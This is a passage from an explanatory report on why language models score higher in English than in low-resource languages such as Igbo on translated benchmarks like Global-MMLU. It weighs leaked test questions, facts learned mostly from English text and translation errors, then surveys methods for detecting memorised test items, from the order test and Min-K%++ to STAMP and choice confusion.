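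Tan and colleagues then changed the source sentences to see how much the wording mattered. They used Llama to translate the sentences from Portuguese into English, French, Spanish, Vietnamese and Chinese. The new versions often had little wording in common with the originals, and some shared almost nothing except names and numbers, but Bloomz still scored above 60 when it translated them into Tamil. When the researchers replaced one name, date or number in each sentence, Bloomz's scores fell by 5 to 10 points, and when they replaced all of them, by 10 to 20. Llama's scores also fell, by about 5 and 10 points respectively, because the altered sentences no longer matched the reference translations. Memorisation therefore explains only part of Bloomz's fall.

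In a further experiment, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on FLORES sentences that paired English with ten other languages. The model saw translations from English into Tamil, for example, but never from French into Tamil. Its BLEU scores still rose by up to 16 points on most of the pairs it had not seen, though not on translations into Vietnamese or Swahili. It had memorised the Tamil sentences and could reproduce them when given the source in French. Scores on COMET, which compares meaning rather than wording, fell for nearly all pairs, as the model recited some sentences and translated the rest less well.

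These results help explain the uneven carry-over in the other experiments. Names and numbers usually stay the same in translation, so they can link a question in one language to text the model memorised in another. MathQA, whose answer options are mostly numbers, has the highest carry-over, and hiding character names caused the largest losses in the book experiment. If this explanation is right, a history question full of names and dates should carry over well into Yoruba or Igbo, which use the Latin alphabet, while a question about an abstract legal principle should carry over badly. The evidence on the role of the alphabet is mixed. Maithili is the only one of the six new languages that does not use the Latin alphabet, and GPT-4o was worst at naming books in it but best at supplying hidden names.

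Carry-over from English also depends on the form of the answer, and is likely to be higher on a multiple-choice test like Global-MMLU than on a benchmark like MultiLoKo, where the model has to write a short answer itself. A model may recognise a leaked question in Ewe and still be unable to write the answer. Bloomz scored close to zero when it had to translate into Bambara, Ewe, Fon, Kikuyu or Maori, whatever the source language. Multiple-choice tests avoid this difficulty because the answer is a letter, which is the same in every language.

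Yao and colleagues suggest, more generally, that a model has a single store of knowledge and that languages are interfaces to it of varying quality. If so, material leaked in English is available in principle in every language, but the model may fail to retrieve it through a language it reads badly. Carry-over would then be lowest in the languages where the English lead is largest. However, GPT-4o named the book for 76.9% of passages in Sesotho, which is a reason to be cautious about this explanation.

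### What carry-over does to large and small leads

A low carry-over into the weakest languages may be enough to cancel the effect of a leak, because the break-even point is lower there too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 92.9% in English on Global-MMLU and 76.7% in Igbo. If those scores were clean, the break-even carry-over would be 7.1 / 23.3, or about 0.30. For the high-resource languages, which averaged 91.0%, it would be 0.79. Contamination in the published scores would raise both figures somewhat. If 27.7% of the English items had leaked, and each leak corrected any answer the model would otherwise have missed, the figures would be about 0.38 and 0.84.

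Under the same deliberately extreme assumption, the formula gives the true lead over Igbo for any level of carry-over. The measured lead is 16.2 points. The true lead would be 13.5 points with no carry-over, 14.6 with the 0.16 from GPT-4o's hidden-name results, and 19.6 with the 0.75 from its book-naming results. With either of GPT-4o's figures, English leaks don't explain most of the Igbo lead. They might account for a point or two of it, or they might make it look three or four points smaller than it is.

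Small leads are much more sensitive to leaks. Sonnet 4.6's average lead over the high-resource languages is 1.9 points. If carry-over from English were 0.45, about the value that Yao and colleagues' scores imply for carry-over from the Romance languages to English, the true lead would be only half a point. Leaked translations would shrink the reported lead, and they are most common in these same languages. A reported lead of a point or two over French or German could therefore be mostly the result of leaked questions, or it could be smaller than the true lead.

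## The view that the English lead has other causes

Leaked questions explain little of the 16-point English lead over Igbo, even on generous assumptions. Two other explanations, which can both be true, would apply even to a model that had never seen a test question. One is that models learn most of their facts from English text and recall them less well in other languages. The other is that the tests are harder outside English because translation introduces errors and many of the questions are about Western countries.

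### Facts learned mostly from English text

Many English pages mention that Australia's parliament once sat in Melbourne, but there may be hardly any in Igbo that do. A model that learned this from the English pages has memorised the fact itself, so its correct answer in English should count. To answer the same question in Igbo, it has to retrieve a fact it learned in English.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, measured how closely a model's recall of a fact follows the amount of training text about it. They used OLMo-7B, an open model with a searchable and mostly English training corpus, and asked it for 1,197 simple facts, such as the capital of France, in 12 languages. For each fact in each language, they counted the training documents that contained both the subject and the answer. The correlation between the logarithm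 of this count and the chance of a right answer was 0.93. In Russian, the model recalled nearly every fact that had more than 1,000 such documents.

A correlation that high describes the average trend but predicts individual facts less well. When Liu and colleagues used the count alone to predict whether the model would recall each fact, they were right for 60% of the facts in Spanish and 84% in Greek, with the other languages in between. In Catalan, the model recalled 384 facts they had predicted it would miss. They attribute most such cases to transfer from English, where the same facts were common. Transfer seemed to work best between languages that share the Latin alphabet, which fits the small English leads over French and Spanish. But Igbo and Yoruba also use the Latin alphabet, so a shared script is not enough to keep the English lead small.

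Famous facts tend to be common in every language, so these counts don't show whether a model learned a fact from Persian text or carried it over from English. To find out, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) controlled the training data in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*. They took a small English-trained model (572 million parameters) and continued its training on about 55 billion tokens of Persian web text, mixing in some English to help it retain what it had learned. Before this training, they deleted every Persian sentence that mentioned the subject of any of their 500 test facts. If Albert Einstein was a subject, no Persian sentence in the training data mentioned him, so the model could have learned where he died only from English text.

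For each fact, the model had to rank the right answer above four wrong ones that the researchers chose to be plausible. For an Iranian poet's birthplace, for example, the wrong answers would be other large Iranian cities. For comparison, the researchers trained one copy of the model on the full Persian corpus and another on that corpus with a similar amount of unrelated text removed.

| Training | English accuracy | Persian accuracy | English lead |
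|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 55.2% | 26.0% | 29.2 points |
| English, then all the Persian text | 52.6% | 46.6% | 6.0 points |
| English, then Persian text without some unrelated sentences | 54.2% | 47.2% | 7.0 points |
| English, then Persian text without any mention of the subjects | 51.6% | 32.4% | 19.2 points |

Deleting the Persian mentions from the model's training text widened the English lead from 6 points to 19. This is the best evidence that a large English lead can arise merely because a model has read about something in English and not in the other language. Leaks can hardly explain the change, since the researchers compiled their test in 2026 from facts they selected themselves, and the training text is older. The amount of text doesn't explain it either, because deleting unrelated sentences made almost no difference.

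Some facts did transfer from English to Persian. The model trained without the mentions got 39.9% right in Persian among the facts it answered correctly in English, but only 24.4% among those it got wrong in English. The lower figure is close to the English-only model's 26.0% in Persian, which serves as a baseline for a model that knows no Persian. Random guessing would give 20%. If the model would have guessed 24.4% of the facts correctly without any transfer, then about a fifth of what it knew in English carried over. That estimate is rough, because some of its correct English answers were also lucky guesses, and the facts it knew in English may have been a little easier.

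The facts that transferred to Persian were mostly about subjects mentioned often in English text. Among facts the model answered correctly in English, its Persian accuracy was near the floor for subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions. Accuracy reached 51% for subjects with one to ten million mentions, but the copy trained on the full Persian corpus got 82% of the same facts right. Facts about subjects from the Persian-speaking world barely transferred. These subjects had a median of 284 English mentions, compared with about 196,000 for the others.

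A model this small is a poor guide to Claude or Gemini, and Persian shares no script with English. Larger models carry over more knowledge between languages, but still lose a good deal. For *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) looked for topics with an article in only one of 12 language editions of Wikipedia, such as Tobias Meister, the actor who dubs Brad Pitt in German films. They had Gemini write 384 questions from such articles, translated each question into the other 11 languages, and had people check both the questions and the translations.

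Their transfer score is the share of questions answered correctly in the article's language that a model also answers correctly in another language. GPT-4o scored 67%, Gemini 2.0 Pro 65% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 61%, while small open models scored between 17% and 40%. Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 100% from German to Indonesian, but under 25% from Portuguese to Japanese. In the Qwen 2.5 family, larger models answered more questions correctly, but the transfer score levelled off at around 14 billion parameters.

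Goldman and colleagues assume that a topic missing from a language's Wikipedia is also rare in the rest of that language's text, which is plausible but unverified. Their questions are also deliberately obscure, whereas much of MMLU is about things that have articles in French, German and Chinese, so a loss of a third is surely too high an estimate for those languages. A large part of MMLU may be about things that, like Tobias Meister, have no article in Igbo or Chichewa.

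### Understanding the question and recalling the answer

A model can fail on an Igbo question because it does not recall the fact or because it does not understand Igbo well enough. Researchers can separate these two causes by putting the evidence in the prompt, so that the model only has to read it.

Goldman and colleagues did this with Gemini 2.0 Flash. With the question alone, its transfer score was 62%. Naming the language of the original article raised the score to 70%, adding the article's title raised it to 76%, and adding the article's text in its original language raised it to 96%. The model could evidently understand nearly all the questions and answer them in the language of the question, so its earlier failures were mostly failures of recall. The gains from the hints suggest that it had stored some of the missing facts but could not retrieve them from the question alone.

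da Silva and Eicher (2026), in *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, varied the language of the evidence instead. They gave five recent models articles in 18 languages, with the questions and answers always in English. The articles came from the Watchtower Online Library of the Jehovah's Witnesses, one of the few sources with human translations into languages such as Fon and Aymara.

The main results use Token-F1, which measures word overlap between an answer and a reference answer, from 0 for no words in common to 1 for the same words. A correct answer in different words can score well below 1, and the models averaged only 0.456 when they read the article in English. With articles in 16 other languages, the average was 0.078 lower, a drop of about 17%. Portuguese, a well-resourced language treated separately for comparison, was 0.061 below English. The smaller figure of 0.016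 is the average extra loss in the 16 languages relative to Portuguese.

The scoring may explain part of the gap between English and Portuguese. The reference answers are in English and many come from the English articles, so a model that reads the English version can reuse the right words. This advantage would disappear in the comparison with Portuguese, where the extra loss is only about 4% of the Portuguese score.

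The extra loss varied widely between languages. It was 0.059 for Ayacucho Quechua and 0.043 for Fon, while the models did slightly better with Swahili articles than with Portuguese ones. In a small check on 36 questions, supplying the article in English raised scores by 0.147 over supplying no article, but supplying it in Fon raised them by only 0.006, so the models could make almost no use of Fon text. Comprehension is a barrier in the smallest languages, but it is probably not the main reason that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 6 points lower on Global-MMLU in Swahili than in English.

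Memorisation of the articles does not explain the comprehension gap, which was 0.076 for articles old enough to have been in a model's training data and 0.086 for newer ones. Da Silva and Eicher suggest that familiarity with a text may even hide part of the gap, though the difference between the two figures is small enough to be due to chance.

Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where's Waldo?*, ruled out memory more strictly. They gave each model two Wikipedia articles on the same subject, one in English and one in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali. Only the non-English article contained the answer. They kept only questions about facts newer than the model, and only those it could not answer without the articles. Closed models such as GPT-5.5 did about equally well whether the question was in English or in the other language. Three small open models did 12 to 18 points better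 when the question matched the language of the article containing the answer. Reading ability is therefore unlikely to explain much of a gap between English and these five languages for the strongest models, but the study did not test any African languages.

A model can fail to recall a fact in a given language either because it never stored the fact in a form accessible from that language, or because it stored the fact but does not use it when answering. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) estimates the share of each cause by having eight models judge 1,500 claims as true or false in eight languages. The measure is AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random true claim above a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. English was ahead by 0.046 on average. To divide this gap between the two causes, the study used a probe, a simple classifier trained to judge the same claims from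 the model's internal activity. It attributes an estimated 0.026 of the gap to information missing from that activity in the other language, and 0.021 to information that was present but not reflected in the model's own verdict.

Other work suggests that models fail to recall some of the facts they have stored. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) reports that working through a question in several languages improved recall in every model tested. *PolyFact* (2026) summarises research on models' internals that traces many of these failures either to linking the question to a representation shared between languages or to putting the answer into the right words. Trouble with wording the answer should add little to the English lead on Global-MMLU, where the answer is a letter.

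### Errors and Western content in translated tests

A model that knew the facts equally well in every language would still score higher in English if the translated questions were faulty. In one French version of an MMLU question, "Wrong" became "Faux", which turned a moral judgment into a factual one. In a Slovene version of a mathematics problem, feet became metres and the answer no longer followed.

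These examples come from *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026). The researchers studied 651 of DeepL's machine translations of questions from MMLU and two other English benchmarks into official languages of the European Union. They used language models to mark the errors, then compared the accuracy of eight other models on translations with and without errors. The comparison allowed for whether each model had answered the English original correctly and for faults in the original.

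Accuracy was 6 to 8 points lower on translations with at least one marked error. GPT-5.2, whose marking agreed best with that of professional translators, marked errors in 63% of the translated answers. Multiplying that share by the 6.8-point drop from those errors gives a loss of about 4.3 points over the whole test. All the models lost similar amounts, so their ranking stayed the same.

The study is correlational. A long, dense question may be harder to translate and also harder for a model to follow in any language but English, in which case removing the translation errors would recover less than 4.3 points. GPT-5.2 also agreed only moderately with the translators about where the errors were. Still, the 4.3-point estimate is more than twice Claude Sonnet 4.6's average English lead over the high-resource languages. Global-MMLU has better translations than the benchmark in this study, at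 least for major languages, but translation errors could plausibly account for much of a lead that small.

Two other studies support the same general conclusion. Kranti, Bernier-Colborne and colleagues (2025), in *Test Set Quality in Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, corrected errors in French and Telugu test sets and saw some models' scores change by almost 10%. Hupkes and Bogoychev compared human and Google Translate versions of the English questions in MultiLoKo, their benchmark of locally written questions in 31 languages. Every model they tested scored lower on average with the machine translations, by 2% to 34% of its score with the human ones. The effect varied widely between languages, with some scores falling by more than 20 points and those for Russian, Swedish and Urdu generally rising.

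The quality of Global-MMLU's translations varies by language. In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) explain that they started with Google Translate for every language. Paid professionals then edited the Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish versions, and volunteers edited parts of 11 others. For ten more languages, including Swahili and Yoruba, they used OpenAI's professional translations. The remaining 16, among them Igbo, Hausa, Chichewa, Shona and Somali, are entirely machine-translated.

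Two of Sonnet 4.6's largest English leads, over Igbo and Chichewa, are therefore on questions that no human translator checked. But its English lead is also nearly 13 points over Yoruba, which has a professional translation, and only about 4 over Nepali, which does not. No model should be able to answer a question that makes no sense in Igbo, except by a lucky guess, yet Gemini 3 Pro scored 88.1% in Igbo, only 6.3 points below its English score. So unintelligible translations can explain at most about 6 points of Sonnet 4.6's 16-point lead over Igbo, unless Gemini had seen the Igbo questions in training. The other 10 points must come from a difference between the two models, which might include the ability to guess what a clumsy translation was meant to say.

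Even a good translation leaves a benchmark's Western content in place. Singh and colleagues had at least three annotators review each of 2,850 MMLU questions, 50 from each subject. By majority vote, 28% of the questions required cultural or geographical knowledge or familiarity with an English dialect. That share was highest in the humanities, at 68%, and only about 3% in science and mathematics. Of the questions that required regional knowledge, 84.9% were about North America or Europe. Annotators tagged 86.5% of the culture-specific questions as Western, and most of those required knowledge of the United States.

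If this content caused the English lead, the lead should be large on the culture-dependent questions and small on the rest. Singh and colleagues tested 14 models and found only weak evidence of this. Models scored higher on the culture-dependent questions on average, probably because most of these come from the humanities and social sciences, where models do well. Scores varied more between languages on those questions, but among low-resource languages the difference was small, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points on the culture-dependent questions and 6.4 on the others. Igbo speakers may have good reason to object to a test with so much American law and history, but removing those questions would probably not narrow the gap much.

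### Local questions asked in two languages

Western content matters largely because models cannot recall every fact equally well in every language. A Korean question about American law is hard for a model partly because little Korean text discusses American law. By the same reasoning, the English lead should shrink or reverse on questions about Korea. MultiLoKo can be used to test this because it includes an English version of every locally written question.

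Hupkes and Bogoychev call the difference the mother tongue effect, meaning a model's score when it gets the local questions in the local language minus its score on the same questions in English. The models had to give short answers that matched a reference exactly, and even the best got only about 34% right. The effect was positive for seven of the ten models with usable results. It was 6.4 points for Llama 3.1 405B, 6.1 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 3.1 for GPT-4o, and negative mainly for models that did badly overall. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet's apparent effect of 24 points is meaningless, because it answered the English questions in a format that the scoring program could not read.)

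This result is hard to explain by contamination, because people wrote the questions for this benchmark and the models had no earlier copies to memorise in any language. Nor would one expect it if models were simply better at English. The local advantage had to outweigh any benefit the models got from reading the question in their strongest language, so its true size is probably larger than 6 points.

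English still helped in some cases. In a ranking of the languages by score, Bengali came 26th when the questions were in Bengali and 4th when the same questions were in English. The models had apparently learned many of the facts about Bengal but could not retrieve them when asked in Bengali. Knowledge was poorly connected across languages in general. Of the questions that the best models answered correctly in at least one of the two languages, they answered fewer than half correctly in both.

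Hupkes and Bogoychev also compared each language's local questions with translations of the English ones. Within a single language, a model's scores on the two sets could differ by more than 20 points, and the largest gap for GPT-4o was 22. A developer who relied on the translated questions could therefore misjudge which languages need work. However, the differences went in both directions and averaged close to zero for most models, so questions from the English-speaking world did not generally lower scores. Some of the variation must also come from how hard the questions were. Tagalog had the second-highest score on local questions, which the researchers attributed to its writers asking easier ones.

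Exam questions show a similar advantage for the local language. Kang and Kim (2025), in *LLMs Are Globally Multilingual Yet Locally Monolingual*, tested four models on factual questions from Chinese, Korean and Arabic benchmarks, in the original language and in English translation. Scores were higher in the original language in ten of the twelve comparisons. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, for example, scored 78.1% on the Korean questions in Korean and 67.6% in English. Kang and Kim conclude that models usually do better in English because general knowledge is more fully documented in it, and that this advantage disappears when the relevant facts are documented in other languages instead.

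Newer models show the same tendency. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) looks at region-specific questions that a model answered correctly in either English or the original language, but not both. Frontier models got 61% to 73% of these right only in the original language. For open-weight models, the share was 36% to 61%, so some of those models did better in English.

### Where the predictions differ and where they coincide

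| Situation | Leaked English questions | Facts learned mostly in English | Faults in translated tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions that cannot have leaked | No English lead | English lead remains | English lead remains if the other versions are translations |
| Local questions in the local language and in English | No difference | Higher score in the local language | Higher score in the local language, because the English version is the translation |
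| The same English questions in new wording | English score falls | Little change | Little change |
| Corrected translations | Little change | Little change | English lead shrinks |
| Evidence supplied in the prompt | English lead shrinks | English lead shrinks | English lead remains where the question is faulty |

The prediction most specific to contamination is that English scores will fall when the questions are reworded, because memory of a test question depends on its wording far more than memory of a fact does. Only the faulty-test explanation predicts that better translations will shrink the English lead, although a better translation might also make a memorised question easier to recognise.

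The same result often fits more than one explanation. Kang and Kim translated published benchmarks into English with Google Translate. Their models may have done better in Korean because Korean text covers Korean facts, because the Korean questions had leaked, or because the English versions contained errors. *INCLUDE-2.0* acknowledges that translation quality could also have produced the pattern it reports. MultiLoKo is more informative because its questions were new and people translated them, though even good translators may have made some questions harder.

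High scores on facts that are common in English text could reflect either contamination or ordinary learning. Such facts are easier to recall, but quiz and exam writers also tend to ask about them, and pages of leaked questions make them more frequent still. Names can likewise help a model both to recognise a memorised question in translation and to retrieve a fact it learned in English. Contamination, gaps in knowledge and translation errors all predict a larger English lead over languages with little text, because in those languages leaked translations are rare, facts are poorly documented and translation software is least reliable.

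The size of a reported English lead is therefore weak evidence about its cause. For Igbo, missing facts and poor translation are both more plausible than leaks as the main cause, but even there nobody has yet run the Persian experiment on a large model or measured the errors in Global-MMLU's questions. Private exams can separate leaks from the other explanations, but a badly translated one would still produce an English lead in a model that knew every answer.

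## How memorised test questions are detected

Researchers can tell little about the cause of an English lead from its size, so they look for more direct traces of leaked questions in a model's training data or behaviour. Only people who have the training data can search it for copies of the questions. Outsiders can sometimes use token probabilities, which are the probabilities a model assigns to each successive token of a text the tester supplies. Developers of closed models often withhold these, leaving testers with only the model's answers.

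Nearly all of these methods test for exposure rather than score inflation. They provide evidence about e in the inflation formula, but little about r.

### Searching the training data

Developers' overlap filters and most counts of leaked questions in open training data rely on n-gram overlap, or runs of n consecutive words or characters that a test item shares with the training data. The method assumes that leaked copies keep most of the original wording.

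A quiz site might reword the invented question *In which city did Australia's federal parliament meet until 1927?* as *Until 1927, the federal parliament of Australia met in which city?* The longest run of words the two versions share is "in which city", which appears on many unrelated pages, so a search for shared runs of words would miss this copy. Such a search can also raise false alarms. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of SQuAD, a reading benchmark whose passages come from Wikipedia and therefore match any training data that includes Wikipedia.

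Looser matching finds some reworded copies. Li and colleagues scored the word overlap between each MMLU question and a web page from 0 to 1, and counted anything above 0.8 as a leak. One question scored 0.93 against a page that also had the answer. Another page had the question but not the options or answer, which should help a model less. According to *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024), the methods best suited to finding altered copies need substantial resources and the training data.

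For closed models, outsiders have to rely on the developer's own search. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) estimated from a sample of 1,000 questions that about 0.6% of MMLU was in GPT-4's pre-training data, compared with the 29.1% that Li and colleagues found in Common Crawl. The two searches covered different text and probably used different matching rules, but nobody outside OpenAI can work out how much each difference contributed to the gap.

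### The order of the questions

Oren and colleagues devised a test that needs only token probabilities. A benchmark file lists its questions in a fixed order, which is usually arbitrary. A model should assign the published order no higher probability than any other order unless it was trained on the file, in which case it may have learned which question follows which.

The tester joins the questions into one long text in their published order and adds up the log probabilities of its tokens. Then the tester shuffles the questions many times and computes the same total for each shuffled version. The p-value is

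p = (number of shuffled versions more probable than the published one + 1) / (number of shuffled versions + 1)

If the model assigns the published order a higher probability than all 99 shuffled versions, p = 1/100 = 0.01. A model that had never seen the file would produce this result only 1% of the time. If 30 of the shuffled versions were more probable than the published order, p would be 0.31, which is no evidence of a leak.

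This guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the questions were equally likely to appear in any order. Numbered questions and adjacent duplicates violate it, because a model may assign such a file a higher probability in its published order even if it was never trained on the file. Oren and colleagues suspect that at least 14 of MMLU's 57 subject files have this problem, because their test flagged those files for GPT-2, which is older than MMLU, or for BioMedLM, which was trained only on biomedical papers.

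With 99 shuffles, the basic version cannot give a p-value below 0.01. A refined version divides the file into blocks, for example 50 blocks of 20 questions, and shuffles the questions within each block. For each block, the tester subtracts the average log probability of the shuffled versions from that of the published order. The tester then uses a t-test to check whether the mean of the 50 differences is above zero.

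To validate the method, Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on data that included ten test sets, each appearing between 1 and 100 times. All seven sets that appeared ten times or more gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁰. None of the three that appeared once gave a significant result. In further runs, detection became reliable at about four copies.

The order test detects copies of the whole benchmark file, or of long stretches of it. It can miss questions that appear in the training data without their original order, as when a student posts ten of them on a homework site or a developer shuffles them before training. A model can therefore have memorised many of the questions and still get a high p-value.

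### Unusually probable wording

Other methods score each text separately. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) introduced Min-K%, which averages the log probabilities of the 20% of tokens in a text that are least probable under the model. The reasoning is that a text the model was not trained on nearly always has a few words with very low probability, while a text from the training data has fewer.

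Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Min-K%++*, refined the score by comparing each token with the alternatives the model considered in its place:

token score = (log p − μ) / σ

Here p is the probability of the token that actually comes next, μ is the average log probability of all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and σ is the standard deviation of those log probabilities. The score for the text is the average score of its lowest-scoring tokens.

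Suppose the actual next token has a probability of 0.2. If nine other tokens share the remaining 0.8 equally, the actual token is the model's top choice and scores +2. If one other token has all of the remaining 0.8, the actual token is a distant second choice and scores −2. Min-K% would give the token the same score in both cases.

A tester still has to choose a threshold above which a text counts as seen, and the right threshold varies from case to case. The score for a single test item is therefore hard to interpret without scores for similar items that the model has certainly not seen. Researchers usually avoid choosing a threshold by reporting AUROC, which here is the probability that a text from the training data scores higher than one from outside it (0.5 is no better than guessing).

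Detection results depend heavily on which texts are tested. Zhang and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.78 in one setting on a collection called WikiMIA, but on another, MIMIR, the averages for five models are between 0.52 and 0.59. *Gap-K%* (2026) explains that WikiMIA uses dates to divide Wikipedia pages about events into seen and unseen, whereas MIMIR's makers kept the differences between the two groups of text as small as possible. A method could do well on WikiMIA just by telling older events from newer ones. In a retest, *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) reports that Min-K%++ reached 0.82 on GitHub code but no more than 0.60 on Wikipedia, 0.55 on medical papers and 0.54 on general web pages.

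In *STAMP Your Content*, Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025) inserted questions from four benchmarks into a model's training data, with each question appearing once. Min-K%++ and several similar scores were no better than guessing at distinguishing these questions from unseen ones.

### Guessing a hidden wrong option

TS-Guessing (short for "testset slot guessing") needs only the model's written answers, so it works on closed models. Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models*, proposed it. The tester hides one wrong option and tells the model to write it out. The right answer to a factual question follows from the facts, but a wrong option is the question writer's own choice, and a model that has never seen the item has little basis for reproducing it. The Australian item would look like this:

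*In which city did Australia's federal parliament meet until 1927? (A) Sydney (B) Melbourne (C) Canberra (D) [hidden]*

The tester also tells the model that B is the right answer, then compares the model's guess with the hidden option, "Perth". A model that writes "Perth" may remember the item, or it may have guessed from the few large Australian cities not yet on the list. Such a guess would be right perhaps a quarter of the time. Matching a long option is stronger evidence, since a model is unlikely to produce a particular twelve-word sentence by luck.

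*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) applied the method to 513 MMLU questions and six models. It estimates the chance of guessing an option's exact wording as about zero, which is too low for options like "Perth". It also accepts any guess that shares at least half of its tokens with the hidden option. In a second task, the study removes the longest word from each question and flags the item if the model restores it. The stated chance rate of 0.002% is right for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, but almost any language model could restore "parliament" in the Australian question from the words around it, so a flag from this task is weak evidence that the model memorised the item.

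Models also guess some hidden options in questions that cannot have leaked. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on newly generated problems and three public benchmarks. The models reproduced far fewer hidden options in the new problems, which is consistent with the public ones having leaked, but they still got a small percentage right. A better sign of leakage is therefore the difference between a model's success rate on a benchmark and its rate on comparable new questions.

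### Recognising the original wording

The Data Contamination Quiz (DCQ; Golchin and Surdeanu, 2023) tests whether a model can pick out the original wording of a benchmark item. GPT-4 writes decoys by replacing some of the item's words with synonyms, such as *In which town did Australia's national parliament sit until 1927?* The model sees the original among three decoys, with "none of the provided options" as a fifth choice, and the prompt names the benchmark. The method assumes that a model can recognise an item it saw word for word in training.

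Models tend to favour certain answer positions, whatever the options are. To measure this, Golchin and Surdeanu first give a quiz in which all four versions are decoys, and note which positions the model chooses less than a fifth of the time. They then put the originals in one of these unpopular positions, repeat the quiz for each of the others, and report the highest recognition rate as the maximum level of contamination. The minimum corrects for chance:

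minimum = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

p_o is how often the model chose a position when the original was there, and p_e is how often it chose that position when all the options were decoys. If a model picks B 15% of the time when all the options are decoys and 60% of the time when B is the original, the maximum is 60% and the minimum is 0.45 / 0.85 = 53%.

This corrects for position but not for style. GPT-4 has usually altered every version except the original, so a model may prefer the original because it reads more naturally. The benchmark's name also affects the result. Uppadhyay and colleagues gave models the same 100 mathematics questions under the names of two different benchmarks, and the recognition rate changed by 1 to 23 points, depending on the model. Exposure to the questions cannot explain this change.

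### Comparing a released text with withheld rephrasings

STAMP, proposed by Rastogi and colleagues, requires preparation before a benchmark is released. The benchmark's makers have a language model rephrase every question several times. Each version has a different watermark, made by using a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two lists and having the model favour words from one of them. The makers publish one version, chosen at random, and keep the others private.

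Later, a tester measures the perplexity of each version for the model under investigation. Perplexity is low when a model finds a text probable. For each question, the tester subtracts the average perplexity of the private versions from that of the public one, and a paired t-test checks whether the differences are below zero on average:

t = average difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √n)

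With 1,000 questions, an average difference of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 2, t is about −3.2 and p is just under 0.001. Each difference is mostly noise, but a small preference for the public wording becomes clear over 1,000 questions. Because the makers chose the public version at random, a model that never saw it should not prefer it.

Rastogi and colleagues tested this method on a one-billion-parameter model whose training data included each question once among 6.7 billion tokens. They got p-values between 0.0007 and 0.000007 on four benchmarks, including MMLU, and no false alarms on a model that was not trained on the questions. The method is a clear advance on the order test because it can detect questions that appear only once in the training data.

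STAMP cannot be used in this form on MMLU or any other benchmark that is already public, because no withheld versions exist. A tester could compare the published questions with new rephrasings, but Rastogi and colleagues warn against this. Language models tend to prefer text written by language models, and even a classifier that only counted words could tell human originals from rephrasings on four of five benchmarks. A model may therefore prefer one version for reasons unrelated to exposure.

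### Replacing wrong options with right ones

The method that Yao and colleagues call choice confusion makes the questions easier and checks whether the model benefits. The tester replaces every wrong option with the right answer to some other question in the benchmark, then shuffles the options. The Australian item might become:

*In which city did Australia's federal parliament meet until 1927? (A) Mitochondria (B) Negligence (C) Melbourne (D) The Treaty of Versailles*

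A model that remembers the fact should find this version very easy. So should a model that could only narrow the original options down to Sydney and Melbourne, since Melbourne is now the only city listed. Yao and colleagues expect a contaminated model to have more trouble, because it memorised all four options as right answers. They measure the change in accuracy from the original benchmark to the altered one. Uncontaminated models should gain many points, while contaminated ones should gain few or lose some.

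The method detects memorisation only if the model's memory of the items is crude. A model that remembers the letter B will get the altered item wrong, and one that remembers "Melbourne" as a right answer, but not to which question, may also get it wrong. A model that remembers "Melbourne" as the answer to this question has also memorised the item, but it will still answer correctly.

### Detectors on models trained on translated questions

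Yao and colleagues used the English questions to test several detectors on copies of LLaMA3 and Qwen that they had deliberately contaminated. The table shows how many copies each method would flag.

| Method | Sign of exposure | Trained on English questions (6 copies) | Trained on translations (42 copies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order test | p below 0.05 | 2 | 1 |
| N-gram completion | Higher score than the original model | 6 | 1 |
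| Choice confusion | Smaller gain than the original model | 6 | 41 |

The order test's one success with translations is no evidence that it works on them, because a threshold of 0.05 should produce about two false alarms in 42 tests. It also missed four of the six copies trained on the English questions, perhaps because training did not preserve the file's order.

In n-gram completion, the model is given a question and must produce the answer options, and it is scored on how closely its wording matches the original. LLaMA3's score on MMLU rose from 10% to 73% after training on the English questions, but fell to between 2% and 5% after training on translations. Only one translated copy beat the original model, by less than half a point. Yao and colleagues also tried a version of option guessing in which GPT-4o judged whether the guess had the right meaning. The original LLaMA3 got 8.2% of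 the hidden MMLU options right and the copy trained on the English questions got 4.8%, so this test failed to detect contamination even without translation.

Choice confusion did far better. The next table gives the MMLU results.

| Language of the training questions | LLaMA3 on altered MMLU | Change from original MMLU | Qwen on altered MMLU | Change from original MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 90.1% | +26.3 | 77.6% | +17.5 |
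| English | 81.0% | −17.0 | 80.6% | −17.3 |
| Spanish | 62.8% | −17.8 | 72.9% | −4.6 |
| Italian | 70.8% | −9.1 | 70.1% | −5.0 |
| French | 36.5% | −42.7 | 68.7% | −7.5 |
| Chinese | 52.7% | −18.4 | 69.5% | +1.6 |
| Korean | 47.1% | −21.0 | 63.3% | +1.3 |
| Japanese | 42.7% | −23.5 | 66.7% | +4.4 |
| German | 29.5% | −35.8 | 68.1% | −5.1 |

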